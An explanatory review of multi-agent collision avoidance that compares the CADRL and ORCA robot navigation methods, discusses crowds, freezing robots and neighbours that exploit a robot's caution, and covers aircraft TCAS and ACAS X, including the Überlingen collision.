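Suppose that A can continue at 1 m/s or slow to 0.7 m/s. If it continues, it will be 7 metres from its goal after one second, but the network predicts a 2-second delay while A gets around B. If it slows down, it will be 7.3 metres away with a clear path behind B. The scores are 0.74 for continuing and 0.78 for slowing down, which correspond to arrival after 10 and 8.3 seconds, so A slows down. ORCA would choose to continue, if that velocity were permitted, because it is closer to A's preferred velocity.

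CADRL assumes that the neighbour, B, keeps a constant velocity only for the one second that the agent predicts. What B may do after that, including stopping or turning, affects the agent's choice through the value of the predicted state, so CADRL does not have to forecast B's whole path.

Lookahead also makes it easy to respect a robot's physical limits, because the agent can leave out any velocity that its wheels do not allow. Chen and colleagues tested a version that could only move within 30 degrees of its current heading and had a limited turning rate. In random cases with two agents, it lost 0.31 seconds, compared with 0.27 for the unrestricted version.

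The one-second step was a compromise. Everett and colleagues explain that a shorter step leaves the predicted states so close together that the network's errors can outweigh the real differences between them. In the example with A, moving at full speed for one second on a clear path scores 0.024 more than standing still. With a step of a tenth of a second, the difference is only 0.0024. But a longer step means ignoring the neighbour's reactions for longer, which matters more in a crowd. Training failed if the step was too short or too long. Everett and colleagues settled on one second by experiment and admit that it has little theoretical basis. Their 2018 method dropped lookahead and uses a network that outputs a choice of action directly.

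### From one neighbour to many

The network accepts only one neighbour, but an agent in a crowd has several. CADRL handles this with a worst-pair rule. For each velocity, the agent calculates a separate score for every neighbour, as if the others were absent, and keeps the lowest. It then picks the velocity whose lowest score is highest:

$$\mathbf{a}_t = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}}\ \min_i \left[ R(\mathbf{s}^{jn}_{i,t}, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma^{\,\Delta t \cdot v_{pref}}\, V(\hat{\mathbf{s}}^{jn}_{i,t+1}) \right]$$

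Here $i$ runs over the neighbours. With invented scores for two neighbours, B and C, the choice might look like this:

| A's option | Score with B | Score with C | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at full speed | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Straight on, more slowly | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Turn left | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A slows down, although turning left would be the best way to deal with B alone.

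Computation time grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours, and a decision with ten agents took 62 milliseconds. The rule also produced some orderly group behaviour. When six simulated agents swapped places across a circle, they swerved more widely than two agents would and left room in the middle. When three pairs swapped places side by side, the middle pair slowed down to let the outer agents pass first.

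But the lowest pairwise score can overestimate the value of the whole scene. If A has to wait one second for B and then another for C, each pairwise estimate includes only one second of delay, so the lowest score does too, although the real delay is two seconds. The estimate for C also assumes that C is free to make room for A, when B may be blocking C.

In 2017, Chen and colleagues found that the worst-pair rule could bring agents too close together. The nearest neighbour dominated the choice, so an agent could avoid that neighbour and head towards a third agent. In the closest tenth of four-agent tests, CADRL agents came within 0.096 metres of each other, compared with 0.153 metres in two-agent tests. A new network that took in three neighbours at once and trained on groups of up to four raised the four-agent figure to 0.162 metres. Its agents lost only slightly more time, an average of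 0.44 seconds compared with 0.41 under the worst-pair rule.

### How CADRL compared with ORCA

For the main test in 2016, Chen and colleagues generated 100 random cases for each group size. The agents had radii of 0.3 to 0.5 metres and preferred speeds of 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, roughly like pedestrians. All agents in a run used the same method. For each case, the researchers measured the agents' average delay, meaning their extra time to goal. The table gives the mean of these delays over all cases and the 75th percentile, which a quarter of the cases exceeded.

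| Agents | Room | Average, ORCA | Average, CADRL | 75th percentile, ORCA | 75th percentile, CADRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 4 m | 0.46 s | 0.27 s | 0.45 s | 0.33 s |
| 4 | 5 × 5 m | 0.69 s | 0.31 s | 0.85 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 6 × 6 m | 0.65 s | 0.44 s | 0.83 s | 0.56 s |
| 8 | 7 × 7 m | 0.96 s | 0.54 s | 1.33 s | 0.70 s |

CADRL's average delay was 32% to 55% shorter than ORCA's. Most of the gain came from the harder cases, and the two methods were close in the median case. With two agents, ORCA's average delay is longer than its 75th percentile, so a small number of very long detours must account for much of the average. This fits the wide arcs that Chen and colleagues had noticed in individual ORCA runs.

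The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "more than 26%" in the time to reach the goal. This figure refers to the reduction in extra time in hard cases. It matches the 75th percentile for two agents, where the delay fell from 0.45 to 0.33 seconds. On a 4-metre trip at 1 m/s, that saving is less than 3% of the total travel time. For larger groups, the reduction at the 75th percentile was between 32% and 53%. For two agents at the 90th percentile, it was only 23%, so the reduction in hard cases was not always above 26%.

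CADRL generally kept agents farther apart than ORCA did, so closer passes do not generally explain the time it saved. With two agents, the smallest gap averaged 0.199 metres for CADRL and 0.122 for ORCA. CADRL's gap was also larger with four and eight agents, though almost equal with six. This wider margin made CADRL slightly slower than ORCA in near head-on meetings, but CADRL was much faster where paths crossed at angles between 90 and 150 degrees.

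The test suited CADRL in some ways. CADRL was trained to minimise travel time in random encounters of this kind, whereas ORCA only keeps each velocity close to the preferred one. Every neighbour also cooperated, as both methods assume. CADRL was again faster when the same laboratory ran 200 new cases in 2017. Its average delay was 0.25 seconds with two agents and 0.41 with four, compared with 0.46 and 0.86 for ORCA.

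The 2017 paper also tested the approach on a real robot, using the network that takes three neighbours as input. The robot drove at 1.2 m/s through a university building to ten random goals, on average more than 50 metres apart. About ten people a minute came within 2 metres of it, and the safety driver walking behind never had to intervene.

### Learned navigation in 2025 and 2026

CADRL took a list of positions and velocities as input, but many current navigation models use camera images and must navigate unfamiliar places as well as avoid obstacles and other agents. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) places most of these models in two groups: those that output points to drive to and learn mainly from recordings of real robots, and those that follow directions given in words and learn mainly in simulated buildings.

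Both groups use far more data than CADRL did. A well-known 2023 model was trained on more than 100 hours of driving by eight kinds of robots, and a 2025 successor used about 10,000 hours. *Uni-LaViRA* (2026) reports that the largest training sets grew from under 1 million to over 16 million trajectories in about two years. Over the same period, success on a standard simulated test of following directions rose from below 40% to roughly 70%.

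More data has not made collision avoidance reliable in all of these models. *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma et al., 2026) tested five camera-based models on real robots. Four of them drove a loop through an office ten times each, on a robot with no separate collision avoidance, and hit furniture, door frames or pillars in 17 of the 40 runs. The best model had one collision and the worst had nine. The training recordings probably contained too few examples of obstacles and of recovering from mistakes. The tests did not include moving among people, so they do not show how these models would compare with CADRL or ORCA at the task those methods were built for.

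Robots are becoming more common on pavements. ARLnow's *Delivery robots' presence expands in Arlington amid regionwide shift* (2026) describes growing fleets around Washington, D.C.

Some of the newest systems still estimate time to goal, but from images. Milikic, Patel and Frey (2025), in *VLD*, trained a network on about 3,000 hours of video to predict how many steps separate the current view from a picture of the goal. A second network, trained in simulation, steers the robot to reduce that number. On a physical robot, this system reached the goal in 22 of 25 trials, compared with 15 for a system that learned perception and steering together. In simulation the other system did better, with 72% success against 59% on one set of buildings.

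Milikic and colleagues check whether the predicted number of steps falls as the robot gets closer to the goal, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is random. They do not expect the predictions to be exact, because a view of a bedroom does not show how far away the kitchen is. In simulated buildings that the network had not seen, it scored 0.82 within 20 steps of the goal and 0.61 within 100. A correct ordering is enough to choose between moves, including in CADRL, but not to tell whether a delay will last two seconds or ten.

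The training data also mattered. When the network was trained only on real-world recordings, mostly videos of people walking, it gave almost the same estimate for every view. Milikic and colleagues think this was because people in such videos are often not heading for a particular goal. Adding simulated trips with clear destinations fixed the problem. In CADRL's training, every simulated agent already had a goal, and the program could detect when the agent reached it.

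Robots that handle objects also use time-to-goal estimates. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trained a value function with 670 million weights to predict how many steps remain until a robot finishes a task such as folding laundry or making espresso. The robot loses 1 for every step and a large fixed amount for failure. Future losses are not discounted, so when the robot is sure to succeed, the value is proportional to the number of steps that remain. As in CADRL, a risk of failure also lowers this value. During training, the robot learns to favour recorded actions that brought the task closer to completion than the value function predicted. It does not use the value function for lookahead. The full training method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs.

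*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid et al., 2025) shows how such an estimate changes when something goes wrong. Its model predicts a probability for each possible number of remaining steps, whereas CADRL gives only one value. In one run, a robot arm was about to push a peg into a socket, and the model put nearly all the probability on finishing soon. The arm then let go of the peg too early. Within one frame, the prediction spread to cover outcomes from a quick recovery to a much longer one, and it narrowed again once the arm had recovered.

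## What happens when neighbours do not follow the same rule?

A robot on a pavement or in an office will meet many neighbours that do not run its avoidance program. ORCA and CADRL both assume reciprocity, so they can fail around these neighbours in ways that would not show up in tests among identical agents. A neighbour may ignore the robot and keep going, or the robot may guard against that so carefully that it stops moving. A neighbour may also learn that the robot always gives way, and push in front of it.

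### Neighbours that ignore others

When B ignores A, A has to do all of the avoiding. Aircraft systems face the same problem when only one of two aircraft carries the equipment. With ORCA, A can avoid B in the head-on meeting if it replans often enough. CADRL's behaviour is harder to predict, because its network learned from encounters in which B made room.

In their 2016 paper, Chen and colleagues illustrate an encounter in which a non-cooperative agent travels in a straight line and a CADRL agent avoids it by veering further to the left than it would for a cooperative neighbour. They give no statistics, so the example shows that CADRL can avoid such a neighbour but not how often it does. In a second example, a CADRL agent steers around several static obstacles, which the program treats as agents with zero velocity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could get stuck among densely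 packed obstacles, where dead ends can form.

A neighbour B that moves in a straight line at a steady speed is also easy for CADRL, because the one-second lookahead assumes that B will keep its velocity. But if A and B approach each other at a combined 2 m/s, the collision check covers only the last 2 metres between them. Before that, A relies on values that the network learned from cooperative encounters, so it may start to turn too late. If B suddenly sped up or turned towards A, the collision check would be wrong as well.

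CADRL therefore assumes that B will hold its velocity for a second and then cooperate. This mismatch can cause trouble even when B does cooperate. Everett and colleagues (2021) show a crossing in which the value network correctly favours a turn past the neighbour, but the collision check penalises that turn because it assumes the neighbour won't adjust. The agent goes straight on instead, which avoids a collision but is inefficient for both agents.

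### Training among agents that do not cooperate

In 2018, Everett and colleagues introduced GA3C-CADRL, designed to work without assuming that neighbours follow any particular rule. Its network reads the observable state of each neighbour in turn, starting with the furthest, so it can handle any number of them. It then assigns a probability to each of 11 combinations of speed and heading, and after training, the robot takes the most probable one. The network also estimates the value of the state, but this estimate is used only in training.

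Training begins with examples from an existing CADRL network, which teach the agents to reach their goals but not to avoid each other well. The program then simulates about 2 million random encounters, at first with two to four agents and later with up to ten. It randomly assigns each agent one of three policies: act non-cooperatively, stand still, or use the current version of the network. The program learns only from the experiences of agents that use the network.

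Training on this mixture can prepare the network for neighbours that won't move aside. But the network can't identify them, because its input describes only the present moment and doesn't show that a neighbour has failed to react for the past two seconds. At best, the network can choose actions that work well on average for the mix of neighbours used in training.

Everett and colleagues compared the method with SA-CADRL, their 2017 network that takes in three neighbours at once. They ran both on the same 500 random cases for each group size and counted a failure whenever agents collided or one got stuck before reaching its goal.

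| Agents | Room | SA-CADRL: failures (collisions + stuck) | GA3C-CADRL: failures (collisions + stuck) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 4 m | 0.0% (0.0 + 0.0) | 0.0% (0.0 + 0.0) |
| 4 | 4 × 4 m | 2.0% (0.0 + 2.0) | 1.0% (0.8 + 0.2) |
| 6 | 4 × 4 m | 9.4% (1.6 + 7.8) | 1.8% (0.8 + 1.0) |
| 8 | 4 × 4 m | 15.2% (1.6 + 13.6) | 4.2% (3.2 + 1.0) |
| 10 | 6 × 6 m | 20.8% (6.6 + 14.2) | 4.0% (2.4 + 1.6) |

With ten agents, GA3C-CADRL failed in 20 of the 500 cases and SA-CADRL in 104. Most of the improvement came from agents no longer getting stuck. But with four and eight agents, GA3C-CADRL had more collisions than its predecessor.

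These figures almost certainly do not measure how well the method works among neighbours that follow a different rule. Each test case specifies only a start, a goal, a radius and a preferred speed for every agent, and the illustrated runs show all the agents using the same method. In their 2021 paper, Everett and colleagues also describe the simulated agents' policies as identical when comparing a four-agent simulation with real drones. The agents met non-cooperative neighbours in training, but the test appears to have included none.

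The comparison also cannot show how much the mixed training helped, because no two of the versions compared differ only in whether their training partners cooperated. SA-CADRL trained only in small groups. A version of GA3C-CADRL that also trained with no more than four agents failed in 11.0% of the ten-agent cases, so training in larger groups accounts for much of the gain.

The evidence with strangers comes from a robot moving among people. Everett and colleagues (2021) describe a sequence in which a robot with a nominal speed of 1.2 m/s had to reach a goal about 6 metres away among six pedestrians. Three stood still and three walked around, cooperating to varying degrees. The robot reached its goal safely, but the paper gives no failure rate for trials of this kind. People also tend to step out of a robot's way, so even a long run without collisions could be due largely to the pedestrians.

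### The freezing robot problem

A designer who cannot rely on neighbours to cooperate might have the robot assume that none will. This can lead to the freezing robot problem, in which the robot finds no route clear of everyone's forecast path and stops, or makes a long, unnecessary detour. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, examined the problem and tested a remedy in a university cafeteria.

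Poor forecasts seem an obvious cause. If the robot assumes that each person will keep a roughly constant velocity, its uncertainty about their position grows with every second it looks ahead. Many researchers therefore tried to predict each person's movements more precisely.

Trautman shows that even perfect predictions would not solve the problem. Suppose the robot knows exactly where all $n$ people will walk, and treats those paths as fixed. The cost of a robot path $f^R$ is then

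$$J(f^R) = c\,(f^R,\ \bar f^1,\ \dots,\ \bar f^n)$$

where $\bar f^i$ is the known path of person $i$, and $c$ combines the length of the robot's path with penalties for collisions. Each additional person takes up some of the remaining space, so the cost of the best available path rises as the room fills. Uncertainty about the paths only raises it further.

The problem can occur in a sparse crowd too. If a few people walk shoulder to shoulder towards a robot that treats their paths as fixed, the robot has to go around the whole group, although they would have parted to let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot that did not expect people to react took such an evasive path that it hit a wall.

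Assuming that everyone will give way is no better. The robot could then plan any path it liked and expect the crowd to clear it, which Trautman warns would make it overaggressive and potentially dangerous. His own method treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It starts with a separate forecast $p(f^i)$ for each agent, including the robot, and then reduces the probability of any combination of paths in which two agents come close:

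$$p(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n)\ \propto\ \prod_i p(f^i)\ \prod_{i<j}\ \prod_{\tau}\left(1 - \alpha\, e^{-d_{ij}(\tau)^2/2h^2}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}(\tau)$ is the distance between two agents at time $\tau$, $h$ sets the safety margin and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly agents avoid each other. If $\alpha$ is 0.99, the last factor is 0.01 when two agents are in the same place, 0.40 when they are $h$ apart and 0.99 when they are $3h$ apart. In the most probable combination, every agent usually bends its path a little. The robot follows its part of that combination and recalculates as new observations arrive.

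This method also assumes that people will cooperate, but it can correct itself. If a person keeps walking straight, the observations eventually outweigh that assumption, and the robot goes around the person. Trautman reports that this happened in the cafeteria.

He collected data on 488 runs there at busy times. A planner that forecast people's paths without expecting them to react behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of the cooperative method. Assuming that neighbours would not react therefore made the robot less safe as well as slower, partly because its evasive manoeuvres were themselves hazardous. The cooperative method did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control in crowds of nearly one person per square metre, while a common reactive method was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

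Excessive caution can harm a robot's performance even before the robot stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that creeps across an intersection. It also cites an experiment in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, where robots had not yet stopped completely.

ORCA can freeze too, and dense crowds make this more likely. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, simulated a robot in a 3-metre square with 11 to 21 moving pedestrians, running 500 trials at each crowd size. With ORCA, the robot reached its goal without touching anyone in 95.2% of trials with 11 pedestrians but only 74.8% with 21, where it also spent more of its time at a standstill. ORCA had exact measurements of every pedestrian's position and velocity, so poor sensing does not explain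 the decline. The experiment varied crowd density, not whether the pedestrians cooperated.

Zhang and colleagues also trained their own navigation method, which succeeded in 96.2% of trials with 11 pedestrians and 86.4% with 21. The robot was stationary less than 1% of the time. They note that large collision penalties can teach a robot to freeze, because standing still is one way to avoid the penalties. Their method adds a smaller penalty for entering people's personal space and reduces it as more people surround the robot, so that the robot still has an incentive to move in a crowd. Without that reduction, success with 21 pedestrians was 80.4%. Learning does not solve the problem by itself, since two older learned methods succeeded in only 12.0% and 9.8% of trials.

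Designers often have to choose between collisions and stuck robots. When Everett and colleagues tested ORCA in 2021, numerical errors caused a collision in more than half of the ten-agent cases. Having the agents treat every radius as 5% larger reduced the collisions but left more agents stuck.

### Neighbours that take advantage of caution

While training CADRL, Chen and colleagues found that agents could learn to exploit each other, even though both used the same network. An agent would often head straight for its goal and rely on the other to yield, because the reward did not account for its neighbour's delay.

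To discourage such behaviour, the training program compares the two agents' extra time to goal after each simulated encounter. If an agent's own extra time is below 1 second and its neighbour's is above 2 seconds, the program subtracts 0.1 from the agent's training value. Both conditions must hold:

| Agent's extra time | Neighbour's extra time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2.5 s | 0.1 |
| 0.2 s | 8.0 s | 0.1 |
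| 0.2 s | 1.9 s | None |
| 1.1 s | 8.0 s | None |

The penalty is large compared with ordinary delays. For an agent that is 8 metres from its goal and prefers 1 m/s, with a discount factor of 0.97, the penalty lowers the value from 0.78 to 0.68, about as much as a 4.5-second delay would. But the penalty does not grow with the harm. It is the same whether the agent delays a neighbour by 2.5 seconds or 8 seconds, and there is no penalty for a delay of 1.9 seconds.

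The program can calculate the neighbour's extra time because the simulator contains both agents' goals and preferred speeds. A robot among unfamiliar agents lacks this information about them. The penalty also affects only agents trained with it, so it doesn't stop another company's robot from exploiting a CADRL robot.

A simple game shows why such a neighbour would do so. A and B are about to meet at a crossing, and each must either go or yield. The table gives illustrative delays in seconds, with A's first.

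| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 100, 100 | 0, 3 |
| **A yields** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a crash, each agent loses the equivalent of 100 seconds. An agent that goes while the other yields loses nothing, and the one that yields loses 3 seconds. If both yield, they hesitate and lose 2 seconds each.

Let $q$ be the probability that B goes. A's expected cost is $100q$ if it goes and $3q + 2(1-q)$, or $2 + q$, if it yields. Going is therefore better when

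$$100q < 2 + q, \quad\text{so}\quad q < \tfrac{2}{99} \approx 2\%$$

The more reliably B avoids collisions, the more A gains by going first. If B fails to yield 5% of the time, A should yield, because it would lose an average of 5 seconds by going and about 2 by yielding. If B fails to yield only 1% of the time, A should go, because it would lose an average of 1 second by going and 2 by yielding. If B has a perfect avoidance system, A can always go without losing any time.

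Two agents lose less time in total when one goes and the other yields (3 seconds) than when both yield (4 seconds). If the same agent goes first every time, however, the other bears the whole loss, which comes to a minute over 20 meetings. A rule that gave each agent priority half of the time would share the loss equally, but both would have to follow it.

The 2% threshold depends on how bad a crash would be. If a crash were as bad as a 10-second delay, A would do better to wait only if the chance of B failing to yield were above 22%. If it were as bad as a 1,000-second delay, the threshold would be 0.2%, so even a small chance that B won't stop would be enough to deter A.

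In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) used this idea to control a real vehicle. They argue that if a vehicle always yields, pedestrians quickly learn to walk in front of it, and it may never get through. Their model divides the approach to a crossing into short turns in which the vehicle and the pedestrian each choose to go fast or slow. For every pair of positions, a program works backwards from the collision point to find a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. In the solution, both become more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to.

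In the experiment, 27 pedestrians each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and an operator on board could cut the power at any moment. The pedestrians had to walk in small steps to match the vehicle's speed. The chance that a pedestrian had yielded rose from about zero at 4 metres from the collision point to nearly one at the collision point, as the model predicts.

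The pedestrians seemed to treat a collision as a small loss. The model fitted their behaviour best when a collision counted as a loss of 3 seconds, while the vehicle's controller used 100. Soni and Fox suggest several reasons: the very slow vehicle was unlikely to hurt anyone, the pedestrians knew that the operator could stop it, and the model counted an uncomfortably close pass as a collision. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat a vehicle at normal speed.

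Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle 43%. This does not show that the strategy prevents exploitation, because the experimenters moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close, and they did not test a vehicle that always yielded for comparison. But the operator had to make three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved all said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. These few people behaved as the game predicts, pushing harder because they expected the vehicle to stop.

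People may also feel freer to exploit a machine than another person. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who played games for small sums of money, with 604 earlier players in the United States. Each person played once, with either a human or an AI partner. In one game, the first player could take 30 points for each player or trust the second player to choose. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

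In games played for money, players in the United States cooperated less with AI partners than with humans, and felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. Players in Japan cooperated equally with both. The games did not involve moving vehicles, so they do not show how often people would cut in front of a robot, but they suggest that the same courteous behaviour by a robot could work well in one country and be exploited in another.

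Occasionally refusing to yield can deter a neighbour that weighs the risk, but not one that isn't paying attention. In the game above, A loses 3 seconds each time it yields to a neighbour that always goes. If A refuses to yield 2% of the time, its average loss against an inattentive neighbour rises to about 5 seconds, because each refusal ends in a crash. Soni and Fox point to a less dangerous deterrent, in which the vehicle sometimes comes close enough to make a pedestrian uncomfortable without touching them. This still works only if the neighbour notices the vehicle, and an inattentive neighbour may look the same as an exploitative one until it is too late to stop.

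## What does aircraft collision avoidance show about value tables in use?

Pilots cannot assume that every aircraft they meet carries avoidance equipment, or that its crew will follow the same rule. Regulators require large aircraft to carry a system that works in either case, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), uses a table of values computed in advance to choose manoeuvres. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews both systems, which are now international standards.

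Both systems are a last resort. Eastbound and westbound flights use different altitudes, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by radio. The onboard system matters only when these measures have failed and a collision may be less than a minute away. It then advises the pilots, who fly the manoeuvre.

### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS sends radio signals up to once a second. Transponders on nearby aircraft reply automatically, usually with their altitude, and TCAS calculates the distance from the time each reply takes. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, explain that TCAS cannot measure direction well enough to choose between a left and a right turn. It therefore advises only on climbing and descending.

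The system first assumes that both aircraft will keep their current velocities, and calculates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If a collision looks possible within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, it alerts the pilots to the traffic. At 15 to 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, which recommends a manoeuvre.

To pick a direction, TCAS compares a standard climb with a standard descent. In both, the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity to 1,500 feet per minute, while the other aircraft, the intruder, continues at its current vertical rate. TCAS chooses the direction that leaves more vertical distance between them. It then picks the mildest advisory in that direction that still leaves enough room, such as 400 feet (about 120 metres). For an aircraft already descending, this may only mean descending more slowly.

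Unlike ORCA, TCAS plans for its own aircraft to do all of the avoiding. An aircraft in level flight that starts the standard climb 25 seconds before the closest point gains about 460 feet, which is enough separation without help from the intruder.

### Agreeing on opposite directions

If two aircraft at the same altitude both have TCAS and both climb 460 feet, they will still be at the same altitude. Aircraft can break this tie by using a message, while robots that only observe each other need a convention or random choices.

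Every modern transponder has a unique 24-bit address, and the aircraft with the lower address is the leader. It chooses its manoeuvre first and sends the other aircraft a restriction, either "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Descend". The follower may then choose any manoeuvre that respects the restriction. If both systems have already picked the same direction, the leader keeps its choice and the follower reverses. Because addresses don't depend on position or speed, they break ties even when the geometry is symmetrical.

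ACAS X uses the same scheme, so it can coordinate with older TCAS equipment. It adds a large penalty to any manoeuvre that would break the restriction. Some versions of ACAS X steer unmanned aircraft sideways, and turns are harder to coordinate than climbs. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn in the same direction, for example both to the right, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross, the best combination is less clear, so a version called ACAS Xu looks up the restriction in a second table.

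The deployed systems therefore communicate when they can, unlike the robots in the formal problem, but they exchange very little about their plans. The follower can infer from the restriction which way the leader will go in the next few seconds, but neither aircraft learns the other's destination. Kuchar and Drumm write that even knowing the altitude at which an intruder intends to level off would greatly improve the advice.

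### What a second system adds

Katz and colleagues cite a 2009 simulation study which estimated that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews respond.

Avoidance can therefore be effective, at least for aircraft, even when the intruder does nothing to help. One system alone prevents seven-eighths of the collisions. Cooperation is still valuable, because a second system prevents about seven-eighths of those that remain.

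That gain depends on how both crews respond as well as on the equipment. Kuchar and Drumm report simulations of European traffic in which TCAS cut the risk to 2% of its original level when both pilots followed their advisories, and to 23% when one pilot did not respond.

Pilots often do not respond to TCAS advisories as the system assumes. Kuchar and Drumm describe eight months of radar monitoring around Boston in 2005 and 2006. After an advisory to climb, only 13% of pilots reacted as quickly and strongly as assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24% went the opposite way. Some of the pilots in this last group had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they did not need to climb.

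Katz and colleagues report that the rate of mid-air collisions involving passenger and cargo jets has fallen nearly 100-fold since 1970, to about one in 650 million flight hours, while traffic grew eightfold. This is consistent with a large benefit from collision avoidance systems, but accident records cannot isolate their effect because air traffic control, procedures and training also improved over that period.

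### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided at night over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS units of the same model. The timeline below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
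|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev crew begins a descent, and the Boeing crew does so two seconds later |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not hear it |
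| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, the copilot said that TCAS was advising a climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Under the TCAS manufacturer's guide, pilots were to follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction. But the Tupolev's flight manual listed keeping a lookout and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and described TCAS as an additional aid. BFU named these incomplete and partly contradictory regulations as one of the systemic causes. The controller was also working alone at two workstations and had no automatic display of the TCAS advisories. Procedures now give the advisory priority over the controller's instructions.

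TCAS can reverse its advice during an encounter, and a reversal would probably have saved both aircraft, since the Tupolev was already descending and the Boeing's crew was following its advisories. Kuchar and Drumm explain that only the aircraft with the lower address, the Tupolev, could start a reversal. Its TCAS unit checked whether the current advisory would still work by projecting the Tupolev's path as if it were climbing. Until the last few seconds, that projection showed a safe pass, although the Tupolev was descending. A reversal would also have been blocked if the Boeing had had the lower address, because the rules required a vertical gap of at least 100 feet and the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude throughout the encounter.

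The collision shows how reciprocity can fail between two identical systems. Each TCAS unit calculated a compatible manoeuvre, but the Tupolev's crew followed the air traffic controller instead. The system wrongly kept predicting the aircraft's motion from the advice it had given, even though it could measure what the aircraft was doing.

European monitors found ten encounters, including Überlingen, in which a pilot flew against an advisory, TCAS issued no reversal, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. They estimated that this happened more than 50 times a year in Europe. In a similar near miss close to Boston in 2005, only one of the aircraft had TCAS. Its pilot was advised to descend, and the other pilot also descended, presumably after seeing the aircraft and trying to avoid it. Both then descended faster, and they passed within 100 feet vertically and about 550 metres horizontally.

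European engineers proposed that TCAS should check the aircraft's recent movement before assuming that the crew was following the advisory, and that the 100-foot condition should be dropped. In simulations where one crew ignored its advisory, the changes increased the separation in 92% of the encounters they affected. They prevented a near miss in 22% of those encounters and caused a near miss in 2%.

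### How ACAS X computes its table

Engineers found TCAS hard to improve because its many rules interact. A small change can alter the collision risk and the number of false alarms in ways that are difficult to predict. For ACAS X, designers instead set a penalty for each bad outcome, and a program calculates the manoeuvre with the lowest expected penalty in every situation.

The ACAS X tables are not all public, but Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built a simplified open version of the system that advises on climbing and descending. It describes each situation with five variables:

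| State variable | Range | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −8,000 to 8,000 feet | 65 |
| Own vertical rate | −6,000 to 6,000 feet per minute | 39 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −6,000 to 6,000 feet per minute | 39 |
| Time until the aircraft are too close horizontally | 0 to 40 seconds | 41 |
| Previous advisory | nine options | 9 |

The fourth variable reduces the horizontal situation to one countdown. Climbing and descending do not change the horizontal paths much, so the program only needs the time left to create vertical separation. Even so, the grid has about 36 million states. With nine advisories for each state, the table holds about 330 million numbers.

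Each number is the expected future cost $Q(s,a)$ of giving advisory $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\ \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $C$ is the immediate cost and $T$ is the probability that the next state will be $s'$. (Julian and Kochenderfer write this with rewards instead of costs, and include a discount factor.) A near miss has a very large cost, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one, which discourages needless alerts.

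The program starts where the countdown is zero, because the outcome there is known, and works backwards one second at a time. In a toy version, the aircraft collide if they are level at zero. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000, and each second of advice carries a penalty of 10. Without advice, the height difference stays the same with probability 0.5, or moves one step up or down with probability 0.25 each. A climb or descent shifts all three outcomes by one step.

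| Seconds left | Own aircraft's height | No advisory | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level with intruder | 500 | 260 | 260 |
| 1 | 1 step above | 250 | 10 | 510 |
| 1 | 2 steps above | 0 | 10 | 260 |
| 2 | Level with intruder | 135 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 1 step above | 70 | 12.5 | 145 |
| 2 | 2 steps above | 2.5 | 10 | 80 |

With one second left and the own aircraft one step above, the aircraft has a 25% chance of ending up level, so giving no advice costs 250. With two seconds left, the program averages the lowest costs from the one-second rows, so giving no advice at one step above costs 0.25 × 260 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 70.

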